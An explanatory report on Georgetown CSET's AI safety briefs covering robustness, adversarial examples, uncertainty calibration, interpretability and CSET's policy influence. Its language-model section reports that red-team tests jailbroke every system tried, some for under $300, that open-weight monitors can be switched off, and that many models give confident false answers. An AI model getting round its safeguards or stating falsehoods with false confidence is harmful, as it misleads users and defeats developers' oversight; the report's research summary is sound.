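# Georgetown CSET's Research on AI Safety and Assessment

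## How CSET explains AI safety to policymakers

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization in Washington, D.C., within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It opened in January 2019 to study how emerging technologies affect security and to provide nonpartisan analysis to the policy community, according to Georgetown University's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Its readers are mostly people in government, and its 2025 annual report lists briefings for congressional staff, national security agencies and military leaders (CSET, 2026). Part of its research agenda comes from questions those readers send in, according to CSET's *Funding Policy*.

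Most of CSET's early money came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The grant page, Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists $55 million at the launch and two further grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million. The total, just under $102 million, is consistent with the "more than $100 million" that CSET announced for 2019 to 2025. CSET's 2025 donor list does not include the foundation. When it first funded CSET, Open Philanthropy thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and it counted accidents among the most important potential risks from advanced AI. It also worried that a think tank drawing attention to AI and security could lead to premature regulation.

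Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before helping to found CSET. She became interim executive director in September 2025 (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025), and her staff page now lists her as executive director (CSET, *Helen Toner*). Her co-author Tim Rudner is an assistant professor of statistical sciences at the University of Toronto and an AI Fellow at CSET.

Between 2021 and 2024, Rudner and Toner wrote a series of five short briefs titled *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The first three, published in the first half of 2021, were an overview, a brief on robustness and adversarial examples (inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong), and one on interpretability, which is how far people can understand why a model produces its outputs. The fourth, on specification, followed in December 2021, according to CSET's *Exploring Clusters of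 Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. The fifth, on how a model can report its own uncertainty, was published in June 2024. In the introduction to the specification brief, Rudner and Toner describe it as an overview "for a policy audience", and the whole series is written at that level.

### Models, parameters and training

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior depends on numbers, called parameters, that an automatic procedure has adjusted to fit data. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as opening a valve when the pressure passes a certain level. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples and a formula, called the objective function, for scoring the model's answers. The model produces an answer for each example, the formula scores the answers, and the procedure slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that improves the score. Training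 repeats this process a very large number of times.

Most of the models discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of many small units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a parameter, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A photograph goes in as a grid of pixel values, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label.

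No single step in a model's computation is hard to follow, but the number of steps makes the whole difficult to understand. Toner and Acharya (2022) point out in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* that looking inside the "black box" is easy enough, but that the millions or billions of parameters inside are extremely difficult to make sense of.

### The contrast with aircraft

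Rudner and Toner base their 2021 CSET overview on a comparison between machine learning and older engineering. Engineers have used control theory, the mathematics of keeping a physical system on course, to validate the complex systems in aircraft and cars and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure. No one can yet offer a similar guarantee for modern machine learning systems, so many of them may fail in use when they meet situations no one foresaw. Such failures do more damage as machine learning spreads into areas where safety and security are critical.

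*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a longer CSET brief published that July, explains the gap more fully. Engineers validate older automated systems by either exhaustive testing or mathematical analysis. A modern AI system can run millions or billions of calculations behind every action, which leaves too many possibilities to test, so companies often check a small sample of decisions by hand. Sampling can show that a system behaves acceptably on average, but it gives no confidence about extreme cases.

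If a tester checks 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about one in a thousand. To conclude that it is below one in a million, they need about three million decisions without an error. Both conclusions hold only for inputs that resemble the sample.

Later work mostly supports this contrast. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes a formal finding that putting machine learning components safely into physical systems "requires a new engineering discipline". In March 2026, the New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* still judged general-purpose models unable to meet the standard for safety-critical use. But the comparison makes aviation look slightly better than it is. Arnold and Toner themselves cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which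 contains no machine learning. It went through development, testing and certification under extreme time pressure, and two crashes killed hundreds of people. Validation methods for aircraft help only when companies and regulators take the time to apply them.

### Robustness, specification and assurance

The overview sorts the resulting problems into three categories. Robustness is a system's ability to stay within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. Specification is the task of making the system's behavior match what its designers intended. Assurance is human operators' ability to analyze and understand the system.

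Arnold and Toner illustrate the categories with invented accidents, most of them modeled on real incidents. In one, a large utility called Enercorp runs its power stations with a program called OptiVolt. OptiVolt reads live data on everything from the weather to the economy, predicts energy prices and profits minute by minute, and starts or stops plants automatically. An engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a massive oversupply of energy into a public feed. The mistake lasts only a few seconds, but in that time OptiVolt shuts down several major plants, causing a regional blackout. This is a failure of robustness, because an abnormal input made the system malfunction.

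A year later, Enercorp is running a new version of the software that discards obviously wrong data. A heat wave arrives and electricity prices soar. The software rapidly ramps plants up and down to exploit local price differences, and the company makes huge profits. But the algorithm does not account for wear on the equipment, and in the fifth week dozens of turbines fail and the blackouts return. The data were genuine this time, so the filter Enercorp added after the first blackout did not help. This was a failure of specification, because the software optimized for the goal Enercorp had set and that goal was incomplete.

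Arnold and Toner use other systems to illustrate assurance, but OptiVolt would also work as an example. A lack of assurance would not have started the blackout in the first accident, but it would have removed the last chance to stop it. An Enercorp operator who saw the plants begin to shut down would need to know whether the software had detected a real glut or taken in bad data. The operator could not tell this from the parameters and would have only seconds to decide. If OptiVolt had been right for months, the operator might not try to step in. In the brief's own scenario about an ambulance-routing system, dispatchers watch calls from all over New York go to a few hospitals in Queens and do nothing, because the system's earlier odd decisions had always turned out well.

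### Where the categories come from and what they leave out

Arnold and Toner credit this scheme to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at the AI company DeepMind, and link to the team's 2018 post "Building safe artificial intelligence". The organizers of a 2019 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, used the same three headings and also attributed them to Ortega and colleagues. The workshop description, *Safe Machine Learning*, defines assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling a system before and during its operation. The two CSET briefs define assurance differently from each other. Rudner and Toner include understanding a system but not controlling it, while Arnold and Toner, writing a few months later, say an assurance failure occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system.

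*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) divides the field differently, into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring and alignment correspond roughly to CSET's assurance and specification, but systemic safety, which concerns the wider setting in which people handle a system, has no counterpart.

Some of the scheme's omissions are deliberate. Rudner and Toner say that integrating AI systems into existing networks and training operators deserve substantial attention, but they don't cover either. They also exclude misuse, because they define AI safety as technical research on *unintended* behavior. Under this definition, an attacker who tricks a model into an error exposes a safety problem, specifically one of robustness, but a fraudster whose model writes convincing letters exactly as requested does not.

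In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a much wider definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. These harms would include bias, breaches of privacy, misinformation and economic harm as well as catastrophes. They reach this definition by asking which concept of AI safety would be best to have, regardless of what researchers now mean by the term. They argue that a wide concept shows how much the work on social harms and the work on catastrophic harms have in common, and that it forces people to judge each effort on its merits. They also think the definition matters in practice because it influences research priorities and determines which experts are heard in political debates.

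Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against two habits among safety researchers: reserving the term "AI safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems, and treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. They quote CSET's definition as a sign that something like their own view is already common. That reading is generous, because CSET's wording covers only machine learning research into unintended behavior, which excludes misuse and most work on governance, and its comparison with aircraft reflects a safety engineering approach.

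Toner's own account of AI risk is broader than the one in the briefs. In an interview with Corr (2022), in *The Risks of AI*, she used a breakdown that she credited to Zwetsloot and Dafoe. It divides the risks into accidents, meaning unintended outcomes; misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm; and structural changes, meaning how progress in AI reshapes the systems and dynamics around it. Her examples of unintended outcomes included discrimination in loan applications and criminal sentencing. The accidents category therefore already covers much of what Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to include, and the disagreement over the rest is largely about terminology, since Toner recognizes misuse and structural change as risks but does not classify them as "AI safety". Her narrower usage is workable as long as readers remember that a model could do well on robustness, specification and assurance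 and still be very dangerous if someone misused it.

### From categories to policy advice

The brief *AI Accidents* turns the categories into recommendations. Arnold and Toner first list conditions that make accidents more likely or more severe: competitive pressure, complex systems whose parts depend on one another, operation too fast for people to intervene, untrained or distracted users, and the use of one model in many places at once. For example, if a fleet of self-driving cars shares an image recognition algorithm, a single flaw in it could make any of the cars crash. The list also includes integration and operator training, which the overview had set aside.

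In 2021 experts had not agreed on what counts as safe AI, and testers lacked a shared method for judging how accident-prone a deployed system was. So Arnold and Toner recommended that Congress fund a National AI Testbed and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, build it. The testbed would be a digital platform with standardized datasets, code and testing environments on which public and private developers could stress-test their systems. Congress had already instructed NIST, in the 2021 defense authorization act, to draw up technical standards for AI systems and a framework for reducing AI risks, and the testbed would complement that work.

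This proposal is slightly at odds with the rest of the brief. If nobody can test a modern AI system exhaustively, a testbed cannot provide the kind of guarantee that aircraft have. It would still be useful for exposing known weaknesses and comparing systems, but it would have caught OptiVolt's first failure only if someone had thought to include false data about an energy glut.

Arnold and Toner also recommended that the government consider a repository of AI accidents and near misses, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation database. Reports of real failures could give testers situations to check that they had not imagined. To get companies to contribute, officials could protect confidential business information, set common reporting standards or make some disclosures mandatory. The brief also recommends that the government fund safety research and cooperate with other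 countries through standards bodies and research alliances, possibly even with China, which faces the same accident risks.

CSET soon built a research program on these subjects. Toner told Corr in January 2022 that a new line of work on standards, testing, safety and accidents was about to get its first full-time researchers. CSET now lists the 2021 overview under its Assessment topic.

### How much safety research there was

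According to Arnold and Toner, almost none of the billions that government and industry spent on AI research each year went to safety. Toner and Acharya measured the scale of safety research by counting papers. They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups publications into clusters by their citations to one another, and looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Reward learning is one approach to specification, in which the model learns what its objective should be as well as how to meet it.

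They began with keywords drawn from three summaries of the field and kept every cluster in which at least 5 percent of papers contained one of the keywords and at least half the papers concerned AI. That left 42 clusters. Reading 20 to 30 titles from each cut the number to 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster and dropped any in which less than 40 percent of the papers looked relevant. Eight clusters survived, with 15,197 papers between them. The five on robustness and interpretability look like this:

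| Category | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant (±10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Creating and defending against adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoor attacks | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
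| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |

The three reward learning clusters account for the other 4,039 papers. The robustness clusters contain almost nothing from before 2014 and began growing rapidly around 2017. The United States produced more papers than China in both categories in the table, and the European Union was a close second in interpretability. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 privacy law may have helped, because it refers to a right to an explanation of how an organization has processed a person's data.

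Roughly 72 percent of the robustness papers are in the first cluster, which deals almost exclusively with adversarial examples, although most of the robustness accidents that Arnold and Toner imagine involve no attacker. The method may explain some of that imbalance. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift", the standard term for a difference between training data and the data a model meets in use, off their keyword list because researchers use it throughout machine learning. This made work on failures without an attacker harder to find. They call the study an initial, exploratory look and warn that many relevant papers are probably in clusters they did not select.

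### Evidence of influence

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies on safe, secure and transparent AI. Baker (2023) responded for CSET the same day in *Making AI (more) Safe, Secure, and Transparent*, which listed a few publications, including the overview and *AI Accidents*. Baker wrote that CSET's research "provides important context to this discussion" but did not suggest that it had shaped the commitments.

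When CSET announced its enlarged grant, it said its research had been cited in reports by bodies including the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. For 2023, it counted more than 300 briefings, eight testimonies and over 600 engagements with decision-makers. CSET compiled these figures and citations itself, and they cover all its work, from Chinese military procurement to biotechnology, so they reveal little about the reach of its safety briefs. The commission's citations are also not entirely independent, since CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was a member.

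Harding and Kirk-Giannini use CSET's definition, which is independent evidence that the wording reached academic debate. Nobody outside CSET appears to have traced any of the White House commitments to the briefs, so the claim that the briefs influenced policy has no independent support yet.

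## Robustness to unfamiliar inputs and the measurement of uncertainty

A machine learning model is useful only if it works on inputs that were not in its training data. In CSET's 2021 brief on robustness, Rudner and Toner observe that neural networks are better at this than many other methods. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white photographs will probably cope with similar photographs in color. But it will not recognize a fish if its training data contained none. People cannot always guess which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model. Adversarial examples are especially hard because the altered input can look identical to the original.

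### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest explanation uses a linear classifier, a program that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means one label and a negative score means the other. Suppose someone can change each input by no more than a small amount, e, and wants to move the score as far as possible. To raise it, they increase every input that has a positive weight and decrease every input that has a negative one. To lower it, they do the reverse. Either way, all the changes push the score in the same direction:

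change in score = e × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

With 1,000 weights of size 0.1, the sum is 100, so an e of 0.02 moves the score by 2. An input that scored +1 then scores −1 and gets the wrong label, although none of its values changed by more than 0.02. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.06. The effect grows with the number of values in the input. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and with weights of the same size the score could move by 300.

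*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed this account as a simpler alternative to theories that attributed adversarial examples to the complexity of neural networks. As *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) describes it, the hypothesis is that the networks, though not linear, are nearly linear over large regions of possible inputs. The 2022 paper also discusses a geometric argument that explains why adversarial examples are so common. That argument does not explain why simple methods find them so easily, but near-linearity would.

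Another explanation is that the model learns rules that work on its training data but are easy to exploit. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a CSET brief, describes a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. The rule worked well on the training data because most of the wolves there stood in snow, but anyone who discovered it could fool the model by adding a snow-like pattern to a picture of a husky. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may give weight to thousands of faint patterns that are useful on average but easy to disturb.

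### Adversarial training and its cost

The standard defense is adversarial training. The developer creates altered versions of the training inputs, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the model's parameters until it gets the altered versions right too.

The linear classifier shows why this can reduce accuracy. Suppose each of the 1,000 inputs leans toward the correct answer by 0.01 on average. With weights of 0.1, they add up to a useful score of 1. An attacker who shifts each input by 0.02 in the opposite direction changes that score to −1. A classifier that has to withstand such shifts therefore cannot rely on these inputs, and it loses the information in them even when nobody is attacking.

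Hoffman illustrates the choice with a hypothetical self-driving car. One version crashes once in a million miles under normal conditions. Another is harder to fool but crashes once in a hundred thousand miles, because it ignores certain useful patterns in reflected light. Over ten million miles, the first would crash 10 times and the second 100 times, so the second is worth choosing only if it would prevent more than 90 crashes caused by attacks. That seems unlikely for most cars. The choice is harder in cybersecurity, where the model has to detect attacks. Training a detector on disguised malicious traffic can make it worse at spotting the ordinary kind.

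Defenses also tend to fail under serious attack. Hoffman cites a February 2020 study in which researchers defeated 13 defenses that had appeared at leading conferences, even though each had already been tested against repeated attacks.

### How language models stand

With language models, the main concern is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for jailbreaks by posing as an attacker. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), every system its testers had tried had at least one jailbreak that worked across a range of harmful requests. But the effort required had risen sharply for some systems. An expert took 10 minutes to break one model on requests about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later.

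AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and concluded that resistance depended most on the developer's effort on defenses. Part of that effort goes into separate programs that monitor conversations, so gains in resistance do not show that the models themselves have become much more robust. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can switch these monitors off.

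The differences between developers persisted into 2026. In July, the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. A model can also resist attack by refusing too many requests, a version of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. For that reason, the index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

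### Distribution shift

Many unfamiliar inputs come from distribution shift, the mismatch between training data and real use, rather than from an attacker. In CSET's 2024 brief on uncertainty, Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on San Francisco's roads, where it is unlikely to encounter snow. The car is more likely to fail in a Boston winter.

If the engineers know that the car is going to Boston, they can prepare it for snow, so the problem is fairly manageable. Unexpected shifts are harder to handle because test results hold only for inputs that resemble the test data.

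Uncertainty quantification partly addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. A self-driving car would not have to drive well in snow if it could sound an alarm when it met conditions it could not handle, and a chatbot could show a confidence score beside each answer. But the alarm also has to work in unfamiliar conditions, where the rest of the model is least reliable. Rudner and Toner consider this one of the most important and relatively underexplored problems in machine learning.

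### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The CSET brief gives the example of a system that estimates from an eye scan whether a patient has a retinal disease. If the system is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it rates at 80 percent should show disease. The probability matters even when the predicted label is the same, because a doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1 percent chance of disease differently from one with a 30 percent chance, although neither is likely to have it.

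The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions with similar confidence into bins, finds the gap between average confidence and actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Suppose a system gives each of 100 scans an 80 percent chance of showing disease, and 70 do. The gap is 10 points. It gives each of another 100 scans a 50 percent chance, and 50 show disease, so the gap is zero. The expected calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 5 points.

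In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the result depends on the choice of bins. If 60 of the scans in the 50 percent group were diseased, both groups would be off by 10 points, in opposite directions. If all 200 scans were then put in one bin, the average rating would be 65 percent, the same as the share that is diseased, and the error would disappear.

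A model can also be well calibrated without being informative. In the original example, 120 of the 200 scans are diseased, so a system that rated every scan at 60 percent would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0), where lower is better. The system that rates every scan at 60 percent scores 0.240, and the miscalibrated one scores slightly better, at 0.235, because it partly separates diseased patients from healthy ones.

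### Why a classifier's scores mislead

Most classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities. A program that reads handwritten zip codes, for example, gives each of the ten digits a score, and the scores add up to one. Rudner and Toner give two reasons not to treat such scores as measures of uncertainty.

A neural network's confidence scores can be unreliable partly because training aims at correct answers. The usual objective function penalizes confident mistakes on the training data, but it does not ensure that the scores are calibrated. A network that already gets its training examples right can keep improving its result by pushing its scores closer to 100 percent. An answer scored at 99.9 percent is therefore not reliably more likely to be correct than one scored at 95 percent.

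The other is that the program cannot output "none of the above". Its last step converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100 percent, so only the differences between the scores affect the result. If an insect squashed on the envelope produces a raw score for "8" that is 7 units above all the others, the standard formula assigns "8" a probability of about 99 percent. The calculation does not measure whether the image is a digit. Adding an eleventh option would not solve this, because developers would need training examples of everything that is not a digit.

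### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

The CSET brief sorts the existing methods into four groups. Deterministic methods train a single model to report high uncertainty on selected inputs. A developer might train the model on one dataset, then add another on which its uncertainty should be high. The model is often accurate on familiar data and suitably uncertain on the added data, but there is no guarantee of how it will behave on any other data. A retinal classifier trained to report high uncertainty on blurred scans may still give wrong answers with high confidence at a hospital with different equipment.

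An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the standard deviation is the measure of uncertainty. If five models rate a scan at 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 percent, the average is 80 and the standard deviation is about 1 point. If they rate it at 55, 60, 90, 95 and 100, the average is still 80 but the standard deviation is about 19 points. The models tend to agree on inputs like their training data and diverge elsewhere, so this often works well in practice. But training five models takes roughly five times as much computation as training one, and they aren't guaranteed to diverge on unfamiliar inputs, because models trained on the same snowless roads may all make the same mistake when there is snow.

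Conformal prediction produces a range with a guaranteed minimum chance of containing the true value. For example, a weather model might have made forecasts for 99 past days that were not in its training data. If the 95th smallest error, ignoring sign, is 3 degrees and tomorrow's forecast is 85, the method gives a range of 82 to 88, and the chance that the true temperature falls inside is at least 95 percent.

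The proof starts by adding tomorrow's error to the 99 past ones, which makes 100. If the days are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95 in 100 chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no more than 3 degrees. The proof works for any weather model, though a poor one would give wide ranges.

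The guarantee holds only on average over all days. A method that covered 99 percent of ordinary days and only 59 percent of heat-wave days would still reach 95 percent overall if one day in ten fell in a heat wave. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which distribution shift breaks. If the climate changes so that errors double, the method still adds 3 degrees when it should add 6. Rudner and Toner conclude that the standard assumptions fail in all the applications where people most want better uncertainty estimates.

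That is right about the standard method, but they do not mention extensions that tolerate some kinds of shift. Weighted conformal prediction handles a change in how often each kind of day occurs. If 10 percent of past days had snow and 50 percent of days in the new city will, the error from each snowy day counts five times as much in the ranking, and the error from each day without snow counts about half as much. This restores the guarantee if the frequencies are right and snow causes similar errors in both places. It cannot help the car from San Francisco, because that car's past data include no snowy days to reweight.

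Adaptive methods instead correct the range as results come in. The forecaster might widen the margin by 0.95 degrees after every miss and narrow it by 0.05 degrees after every success. These adjustments balance only when 5 percent of forecasts miss. As long as the errors stay within some limit, the miss rate therefore approaches 5 percent over a long period, however the weather changes. But misses may cluster just after a shift. The method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction, which is available the next day for a temperature forecast but may take months for a diagnosis.

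Bayesian inference assigns probabilities to the possible values of each parameter in a network. It starts with a prior, the probabilities assumed before any data arrive, and updates them using an observation model, which gives the probability of the data under each possible value. Predictions average over the values that remain plausible. According to CSET's brief, exact Bayesian inference is guaranteed to represent a model's uncertainty accurately, but it is infeasible for modern networks, and the approximations researchers use don't have this guarantee.

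The guarantee is weaker than that wording suggests, even with unlimited computing power. An endnote mentions that the method requires a prior and an observation model, but not that both must be right. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of diseased eyes and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy ones. If the prior is that 1 percent of patients have the disease, exact Bayesian inference gives a patient who tests positive about an 8 percent chance of having it. If 10 percent of the clinic's patients actually have it, the correct figure is 50 percent. Enough data will usually correct a poor prior, but not a wrong observation model. For example, a system that treats five photographs of one eye as five separate patients will be too confident even if its calculations are exact.

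Despite these limits, Rudner and Toner report that the methods improve uncertainty estimates in most settings and can often be added to ordinary training. They warn that designers should still plan for cases where a model is highly confident but wrong.

### Whether language models can tell when they are wrong

The brief describes language as a hard case because most questions can be answered correctly in many different wordings. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but a language model gives them different probabilities, so a low probability may reflect the choice of words more than uncertainty about the fact. Many researchers simply ask the model how confident it is.

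ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25 percent confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 although it answered 55 percent of the questions correctly. Brier scores reward accuracy as well as honest confidence, so part of the leaders' advantage is that they knew more. But GPT-5 Nano was exactly as accurate as the volunteer, at 70.5 percent, and had a clearly worse score of 0.133. With only one volunteer, who had a minute per question, the comparison with people is weak.

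Small models can be much worse. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, got 16 percent of answers right. Its calibration error was 78 points when it stated its confidence in words and 50 points when the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to its own output.

Some of this overconfidence seems to come from how models report confidence, not from a lack of information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contained well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that this information was almost unrelated to the pattern that determined their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal reduced the calibration error. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training cut the calibration error from 38 points to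 5. Accuracy stayed at about 35 percent, but the model became much less confident in its wrong answers.

A well-calibrated model can still state falsehoods. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's confidence prevents errors only if it affects what the model answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests this by asking factual questions and letting models decline to answer. When it launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

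Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, uses different questions, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4 percent, so when it did not answer correctly, it nearly always declined or answered only in part. A model could get a rate of zero by declining every question, so Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, whose hallucination rate is 11 percent, has the highest net score, and Gemini 4 Argon is not in the top three.

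## Interpretability and the specification of goals

A confidence score indicates how likely a model's answer is to be wrong, but not how the model reached it. In CSET's March 2021 brief on interpretability, Rudner and Toner describe research into how models reach their answers as a way to provide assurance, because operators need to understand a system to check that it works as intended. They add that many laws and institutions assume someone can explain a decision, whether to a bank customer with a low credit limit or to a court-martial.

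### Why people can read some models

Systems that follow hand-written rules are the easiest to interpret. For example, a simplified autopilot lifts the plane's nose when it drops and rolls right when the plane banks left, so an investigator can later work out which rule caused which movement.

Linear models are also readable. Rudner and Toner's example predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling:

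predicted salary = base + a × age + b × years of schooling

They write that if a, the parameter for age, is much higher than b, the parameter for schooling, the model is treating age as the more important determinant of salary. That is true only if the two inputs vary by similar amounts. Suppose the model adds $500 for each year of age and $2,000 for each year of schooling. If the people in the data differ by up to 40 years in age and up to 10 in schooling, each factor can move the prediction by up to $20,000, so they matter equally even though schooling has the larger parameter. The parameters also depend on units. If the designer recorded age in decades, its parameter would be $5,000, more than schooling's, but the predictions would not change.

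In a neural network, the effect of one parameter depends on many others. Suppose a single unit adds a person's age to three times their years of schooling, subtracts 80, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The next layer adds $300 to the salary for each point of output. For a 30-year-old with 12 years of schooling, the sum is −14, so another year of school adds nothing. For a 50-year-old with the same schooling, the sum is 6, and another year adds $900. The effect of a year of schooling therefore varies from person to person, and real networks contain millions of such units.

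Rudner and Toner, like Toner and Acharya, think "black box" is the wrong term because researchers can look up any parameter. The difficulty is connecting the numbers to concepts people care about and explaining, for example, why the model mistook a cat for a dog. The objection is fair for anyone who has the parameters, but customers of a company that keeps them secret can't see inside the model at all.

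### Saliency maps and feature visualization

A saliency map marks the parts of a photograph that most affected a model's classification. One common version calculates how much the score for "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. The maps in the brief show a model that relied on the dog itself to classify a dog but identified a sailboat partly from the ocean around it.

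An engineer could infer from the second map that the model might miss a sailboat on a trailer, but the map does not confirm this because it covers only one picture. Rudner and Toner note that such maps do not help an observer understand what might have led to a different outcome. In an endnote, they raise a more basic doubt by citing *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues. The paper found that some methods produced similar maps even after the researchers replaced a model's parameters with random numbers, so those maps revealed little about the model even though they looked plausible.

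Feature visualization examines a part of the network instead of a single classification. The software typically starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the chosen part responds as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures show lines for the early layers of an image classifier, textures and patterns for the middle layers, and objects for the later ones. Rudner and Toner point out that these pictures do not help an operator judge whether the system is accurate, fair or reliable. For example, a unit that detects dogs' muzzles could be part of a good classifier or a bad one.

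For now, they advise using simpler, more readable models whenever possible. This is sensible for credit scoring if a short formula predicts defaults about as well as a neural network. It doesn't help with tasks such as translation or writing software, where no simple model performs nearly as well.

### Interpretability in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work is in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the computations inside a network that produce its behavior. Researchers divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for success. By that standard, people understand a network's decision-making if they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal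 such as controlling it.

Even dividing the network is difficult. Single units often respond to several different features, so a picture of one thing that activates a unit may not show the others. The computations can also be unlike anything a person would do. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock-like scale using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers worked out its method only afterward. They also mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Sharkey and colleagues judge that the field has "considerable distance to cover" on most of its goals, and that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind their models' abilities.

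Interpretability research has had specific successes, such as the internal signal of accuracy that researchers used to correct language models' stated confidence. But the 2026 position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* finds that tools for explaining a model's outputs after the fact have had limited impact on developers, domain experts and decision-makers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that interpretability could expose faulty mechanisms behind a model's outputs, but with the condition "if we trusted interpretability". Rudner and Toner's 2021 judgment that existing methods were not yet satisfactory has held up well.

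### Whether anyone tests the explanations

In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner (2025) reviewed research papers on the explainability and interpretability of recommendation systems, which suggest films, products or news. They chose recommendation systems because these often come with explanations, such as "because you watched *Alien*". They studied published research because developers do not always disclose how they evaluate their systems, and because researchers' methods can influence developers'. For each paper, they looked at how the researchers described explainability and what evidence they gave for it.

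The descriptions varied from paper to paper, and researchers did not clearly separate explainability from interpretability. They used five types of evidence, often in combination: case studies of particular examples of a system's output, comparative evaluations against alternatives, parameter tuning (changing the system's settings to see how the results change), surveys of people's views, and operational evaluations of the system in practice. Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*, reports that 88 percent of the papers contained case studies and 63 percent comparative evaluations, but only 19 percent contained surveys and 4 percent operational evaluations.

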